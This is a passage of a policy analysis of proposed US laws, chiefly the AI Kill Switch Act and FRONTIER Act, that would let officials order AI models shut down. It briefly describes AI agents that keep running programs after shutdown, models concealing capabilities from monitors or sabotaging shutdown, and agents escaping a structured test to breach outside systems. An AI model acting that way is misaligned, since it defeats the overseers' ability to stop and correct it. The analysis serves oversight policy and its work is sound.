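TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, supports the idea of a kill switch but told Computer Weekly (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*) that it has to cover whatever an agent can reach, not just the model. An agent may have started programs elsewhere that keep running after the model stops, so companies should be able to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions when they stop the model. They would still have to repair any damage the agent had done.

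A shutdown also depends on someone noticing the problem. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do. A government that spent heavily on shutdown controls and little on monitoring might not know when to use those controls.

Companies need to practice carrying out an order. In a drill, staff could receive an order at night, confirm that it is genuine, find all the copies of a test model and stop them while officials time the response. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises in which government, companies and nonprofits talk through an incident. These discussions are cheaper than a live drill and would show who calls whom, but they probably wouldn't reveal a copy that everyone had forgotten.

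Marlin warns that criminals could steal the shutdown switch, forge an order or hold the system for ransom. A company should confirm any order through a contact it already knows, and no single employee should be able to shut down a major model. These checks take time, perhaps several minutes, but an attacker who could switch off a widely used model might do more damage than the model would have done.

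Even a shutdown that works perfectly wouldn't stop open-weight models that other people run, or copies on foreign servers whose owners ignore American orders. As with export controls, stopping an American company's model achieves little if attackers can switch to an equally capable open one. The company's customers would still lose service immediately, including those using it to defend themselves.

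Shutting down a model could cause serious harm if hospitals or banks depend on it. Suppose a hospital uses the model to flag urgent test results and a bank uses it to screen payments for fraud. If the model stops, nurses have to go through the results by hand, and the bank has to delay payments or let them through unchecked. The hospital may not know that it depends on the model, because it bought the service from another software company.

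OSTP could work with the agencies that oversee hospitals and banks to identify such uses before an emergency. Each customer would need a backup, such as an older model, a competitor's product or a manual procedure, and would have to pay to keep it ready. An older version of the same model is convenient but may have the same flaw. Where possible, officials could first cut a dangerous model's access to outside systems but let a hospital keep using it to read test results for a few hours while switching to its backup. But if the model was giving wrong medical answers, the hospital would have to stop using it at once, and staff on every shift would need to know how to work without it.

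## Writing new legislation: powers, triggers and safeguards

Two House bills from July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop running a dangerous AI model, which no existing law clearly allows. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the secretary of homeland security after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the secretary of commerce, who could act before any harm but would have to justify the order again every 90 days. Neither bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

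### The choices a drafter faces

Congress has to choose who will exercise a new power, and a department head is usually a better choice than the president because courts can review an agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that act, so a company would have fewer grounds for challenging an order the president signed.

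The NSC would be a worse choice because the national security adviser doesn't need Senate confirmation, and a federal appeals court held in 1996 that the council isn't subject to the Freedom of Information Act. OSTP has a Senate-confirmed director but no inspectors or enforcement staff. Both bodies could still advise whoever signs the order, although neither bill gives them a role in emergency orders.

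The drafter also has to decide what triggers the power, which companies it covers, what officials can order, how long an order lasts, what the penalty is for violating it, and who can overturn it. These choices depend on one another. Officials who can act on a risk will sometimes be wrong, so their orders should be short and a court should be able to review them quickly. A longer order is easier to defend if officials have to wait until people have died, but by then it would be too late to prevent an epidemic that a model helped someone start.

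### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and the secretary of homeland security would carry it out through CISA's director.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that has not started selling its model would therefore be exempt, however capable the model was.

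If a law sets its threshold in dollars, the amount of computing needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper. If an hour on an advanced chip costs $2.50, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that is about 5.8 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, the same money buys about 1.2 × 10^26. A new model that took 10^26 operations to train would then fall below the threshold, though it would be no less dangerous.

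The secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, so these numbers are only a starting point. The secretary could correct for falling prices, but could also widen or narrow the law considerably without a vote in Congress. The 90-day deadline looks too short, because agencies usually take years to finish a rule and the bill doesn't exempt this one from public comment.

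**Shutdown capability.** Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut down the whole system. When writing the rule, the secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup. The bill doesn't require companies to practice any of these measures.

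**Incident reports.** A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it, which is too slow for an emergency. OpenAI found the likely connection between its models and the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so its deadline would have been August 4, ten days after it stopped all use of the research model.

The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
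- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover a coding agent that deletes a folder without being asked to. Most large developers probably have something in their records that qualifies, which would give the secretary a lot of choice about whom to pursue.

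The definition is also too narrow in excluding anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing". The July break-in began in a structured test. Government lawyers could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion still applied.

The sponsors present the bill as a response to that incident and to the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. They write in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. But the June case also fits the bill's text poorly, because the bill requires an incident that has already occurred outside testing, whereas the government acted because researchers had shown that people might misuse Fable.

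**Emergency orders.** Once the secretary has consulted the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determined that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to carry out a full shutdown or take a milder measure. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance, by inspection if necessary.

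The action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That wording doesn't require the secretary to weigh the harm a shutdown would do to a hospital or a bank. The secretary has to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but not when issuing an order.

**Duration and review.** The bill sets no end date for an order and no criteria for lifting one. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The company can also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. That court did not rule on the Pentagon's March exclusion of Anthropic until late September.

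**Penalties.** The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would ruin it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about 15 percent of its daily revenue to the same fine, and might pay it for a week while its lawyers went to court.

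### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on the same day. The bill is mostly about routine oversight, but section 8 contains an emergency power.

The routine duties increase with a developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model it deploys and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish its safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to give a licensed "independent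 verification organization" ongoing access to their records. If that organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

The emergency power covers every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things, such as help make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

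This trigger fills two of the gaps in current law by covering internal models and biological risks, but it is much harder to meet than the Kill Switch Act's. The July intrusion exposed some code and created a great deal of work for two companies, but officials would have had trouble showing that it was about to cause a billion dollars in damage.

An order would normally go through these steps:

| Day | Step |
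|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for Commerce's decision, if the developer made its request on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | A final order issued around day 45 lapses unless Commerce renews it |

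Before issuing a provisional order, Commerce must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires a written finding that states the factual basis. At the hearing, Commerce must show adequate evidence for the order. It must lift an order once the danger has passed, and it can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

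These protections are much better than the Kill Switch Act's, but they leave a serious gap in court review. No court could review or suspend a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. If Commerce let the order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The controls on Fable lasted only 18 days, so the FRONTIER Act would have done little to help a court review them.

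An exception covers claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer that accepted the law but claimed that a particular order suppressed its speech might not qualify.

An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer evade it, which could include a cloud company. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's answers. This would prevent a developer from relabeling the same system, but it could also stop work on the next generation of models, since developers often use one model to produce training data for another.

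Commerce could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by rule but could not lower it. If more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, Commerce would need a new law from Congress to cover them.

### Making the new power the only one

The FRONTIER Act's most unusual clause makes section 8 the only way any federal official, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other attempt. A president who ignored the clause would be acting against Congress's expressed will, the category in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

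The clause applies only when the catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. In June, Commerce cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence users would get Anthropic's models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause didn't apply. The developer would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext, which usually requires internal emails and takes several months.

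The clause would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both. The clause forbids reading any other law as authorizing such a restriction unless that law refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. A company facing an order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. Congress would need to choose one secretary or specify how the two powers relate.

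Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trahan prefers Commerce partly because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it". Commerce also has CAISI's testers. CISA has more experience with emergencies, but it is short of staff and lacks expertise in biology. Commerce seems the better choice, although the June letter shows that it can be secretive too.

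### The earlier draft and the reporting bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the much longer Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes provisions for published safety frameworks, independent audits, whistleblower protection, and education and workforce programs, but does not mention a power to order a shutdown. The draft would write CAISI into law with $100 million a year for three years, then end its authorities. It would also extend through fiscal 2035 the law that protects companies when they share information on cyber threats.

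The draft's three-year block on state laws about developing AI drew the most opposition. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The FRONTIER Act blocks state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, but its block has no end date. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the draft but worried that its "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

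Moran's separate bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, went before the House in June. Commerce would set thresholds based on capability or other measures, and covered developers would have seven days to report a dangerous capability or incident. These include attempts to evade oversight, theft of model weights, significant help with cyberattacks or weapons, and an unprompted ability to speed up AI research. The bill's coverage doesn't depend on revenue or release, so it would include models that a company uses only internally.

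The bill would also require developers to report near misses, in which a model almost caused serious harm and only luck or a third party prevented it. This is valuable because a company is otherwise tempted to treat a near miss as proof that its safeguards work. Commerce would have to require faster reports of continuing dangers and tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about them within 48 hours.

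To encourage honesty, the bill would stop the government from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. This exception probably covers a shutdown order based on a report, but the bill leaves this unclear, and a developer would argue that an order to withdraw its product is regulation. A bill that combines reporting with an emergency power should say whether officials can base such an order on a report.

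### The four proposals compared

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 9925 | None; discussion draft | H.R. 9477 |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Commerce secretary | CAISI licenses the auditors | Commerce secretary |
| Main threshold | $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations; more duties for larger developers | $500 million in revenue | Set by Commerce |
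| Trigger for an order | An incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | No shutdown power reported | No shutdown power |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Required for all frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risks | 7 days; faster for imminent or continuing risks |
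| Highest daily fine | $20 million | $10 million, with up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | $1 million | $2 million |
| Court review of orders | D.C. Circuit | Federal trial court in Washington, after a final order | Not applicable | Not applicable |

None of the four is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the science committee. The reporting bill also went to Energy and Commerce, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows Moran as its only sponsor. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

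The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That may help a bill get a vote, but Trump can veto it. Roll Call reported that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves.

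Other bills may emerge. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on one with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a testing program in the Energy Department. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

### How temporary emergencies became permanent

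Congress has tried before to keep emergency powers temporary. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let it end any new emergency by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs a majority in both houses but not the president's signature.

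The Supreme Court undermined that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. The House of Representatives reversed their decision under a law that let either house do so by its own vote. The Court ruled that such a vote was legislative, so the measure had to pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. The same reasoning applied to concurrent resolutions, and in 1985 Congress amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

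The change made it much harder for Congress to end an emergency, because 34 senators can now keep one in force by blocking an override of the president's veto. In 2019 both houses passed a resolution to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed it and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

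Presidents routinely renew national emergencies each year before they expire. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

An expiry date therefore does little to limit a power if the official who holds it can also extend it. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit has some of this weakness, because the commerce secretary can renew an order any number of times. The limit is stricter than the 1976 act, since each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts and a court can review it. But a determined secretary could still keep a model off the market for years if the judge were deferential.

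A stronger kind of expiry would end the power unless Congress voted to continue it. Senator Mike Lee proposed this for national emergencies in 2019, with a limit of 30 days. The president would then need a majority in both houses to keep an emergency in force, instead of the just over one-third of one house needed to sustain a veto. The law would also have to guarantee a vote, because otherwise 41 senators could block an extension by filibuster.

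Congress might let a necessary order lapse through neglect or an unrelated dispute, as it did with the main provisions of the Defense Production Act in September 2025. A judge could instead extend an AI order for the first few months, and Congress would decide only on restrictions that last longer.

### Disclosure, courts and a congressional override

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a clear, temporary power to restrict an AI model, but it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever law the government used, including to restrictions on open-weight models. An export control letter, for example, would have to meet the same conditions as an order under a new statute.

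Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to write. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would send Congress every order within three days and publish final orders with necessary redactions. It would not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might hear about a 45-day shutdown only from the company. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. A short public notice that named the model, the restriction and the legal basis would rarely help an attacker.

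Court review is useful only if it comes while the order still matters. The statute could let a developer sue on the order's first day and require the court to hold a hearing within a week. The court would need to see classified evidence in private. The drawback is that a judge might suspend an order that later proved justified, though a judge who saw good evidence of an immediate danger would be unlikely to take that risk.

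Under *Chadha*, Congress couldn't cancel an order by a vote of one or both houses without sending the measure to the president. It could pass a joint resolution over a veto, but that would almost never happen in time. An expiry date that only Congress can extend would lawfully achieve much the same result, because an order would end unless Congress acted.

### The case against a new power

A future president could use a shutdown power against political opponents or for profit. The Center for American Progress describes a president who blocks one company's model but allows one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Kill Switch Act would make such abuse fairly easy because it defines an incident so broadly that officials could probably find one at any developer they disliked. A federal judge has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for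 its speech. Even a company that eventually won in court might permanently lose customers after a few weeks offline.

If Congress adds a new power and leaves the old ones alone, the president would have one more way to threaten a developer. That risk remains even though a narrower trigger and published reasons would make abuse harder to hide, and even though officials can already pressure companies informally. The Kill Switch Act has this problem because it contains nothing like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause.

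Opponents also worry about innovation. Johnson warned in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Neither bill imposes one, but a company ordered to stop developing a model for 90 days could fall behind competitors that release new models every few months. Companies might also avoid tests that could produce evidence for an order, which would make everyone less safe.

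Mark Beall, who leads the advocacy group AI Policy Network, answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", since customers will trust systems that someone can stop. That is a good argument for requiring companies to have a shutdown capability, but a weaker one for letting the government decide when to use it, because a customer may trust the developer's judgment more than a cabinet secretary's. A more convincing answer is to protect companies that report problems, as Moran's bill does, and to limit how long orders last.

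The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a shutdown could harm hospital patients and others who depend on the models. The law can require officials to try milder measures first and to weigh this harm, but they won't know who uses a model unless someone has collected that information. Without that information and preparatory work on backups, a shutdown could do more damage than the incident it was supposed to stop.

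### The case for one

Presidents facing a dangerous model will act whether or not Congress has given them a suitable law. In June the government used an export statute, which led to a worldwide shutdown that the statute's text probably didn't support. The next president might try a 1934 law about radio stations. Courts may reject such readings of these laws, but only after weeks or months. If they accept one, the president gains a much broader power than Congress voted for.

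A specific statute would avoid most of these problems. The president would have Congress's express authorization, so the major questions doctrine would be much less of an obstacle. Officials could act in the first hour without having to find a foreign user or a chip shortage to justify it. The company would know what evidence the government needed and where to appeal. The government could also stop a model inside an American company, which export controls can't do.

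Skeptics can reply that an administration willing to stretch old laws will stretch a new one. "Imminent" can be read broadly, and judges tend to defer to the executive on national security. Skeptics can also point out that OpenAI stopped its own model in July without an order. Voluntary cooperation may be enough most of the time.

Both points are fair, but the first applies more strongly to the present system, in which officials have used vaguer wording with less review. On the second, an emergency power is meant for a company that refuses to cooperate, and nobody can know in advance whether one will. A narrow power seems better than none if it replaces the improvised methods and expires unless someone outside the executive branch agrees to continue it. A statute without those conditions might well be worse than the current gap.

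### A specimen statute

The outline below combines the FRONTIER Act's structure with the Kill Switch Act's shutdown duty, with changes to address the objections above. The exact numbers are debatable.

1. **Who decides.** The secretary of commerce signs the order after receiving a written technical assessment from CAISI. The OSTP director adds an opinion on that assessment, and the national security adviser brings the affected agencies together within 12 hours. Neither can block the order or issue one.
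2. **Trigger.** The secretary finds that a model is causing, or is likely within 30 days to cause, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Alternatively, the model has escaped its developer's control and is breaking into other people's systems. An escape from a test counts once it affects anyone outside the test.
3. **Coverage.** Orders can reach any developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train, or whose model has shown a listed dangerous capability in CAISI's tests. Internal use counts. Commerce can adjust the threshold in either direction, but Congress has 60 days' notice before a change takes effect.
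4. **Standing duties.** Developers with more than $500 million in revenue keep a current list of copies, maintain a way to stop each one, and hold a drill every year. Every covered developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the danger continues. Commerce may use a report to support an emergency order but not to fine the company for the incident.
5. **What officials can order.** They must choose the least disruptive measure likely to work, and state in writing how it will affect hospitals, banks and other essential services. They can't demand changes to a model's political content, a payment, or a share in the company.
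6. **Duration.** An order ends after 14 days. A judge can extend it to a total of 90 days, and only an act of Congress can extend it further. Both houses must hold a vote if the president requests an extension.
7. **Court review.** The developer can sue immediately in the federal trial court in Washington, which holds a hearing within seven days. The government has to prove its case. If the order forbids publishing model weights, the government must itself ask the court for approval within three days.
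8. **Disclosure.** Congress receives the order and the evidence within 24 hours. The public receives a notice within 72 hours that names the model, the restriction and the legal basis.
9. **Penalties and protection.** Disobeying an order costs up to $20 million a day or 10 percent of the developer's average daily revenue, whichever is greater. A company that obeys is not liable to its customers for doing so, even if a court later overturns the order. Neither House bill's emergency provisions include this protection.
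10. **Other laws.** Officials may not use any other statute to stop a model's domestic development, release or use on safety grounds. They may still use export controls and sanctions against named foreign users.
11. **Expiry of the act.** The whole statute ends after three years unless Congress renews it.

Under this outline, Commerce could have ordered OpenAI to stop its research model in July as soon as officials knew whose model it was. In June, Commerce would have needed evidence that the Fable jailbreak was likely to cause very serious harm, and it probably couldn't have met that test with the public record alone. If the secretary had acted on classified evidence, a judge would have seen that evidence within seven days after Anthropic sued, and the restrictions would have ended on June 26 unless the judge extended them.
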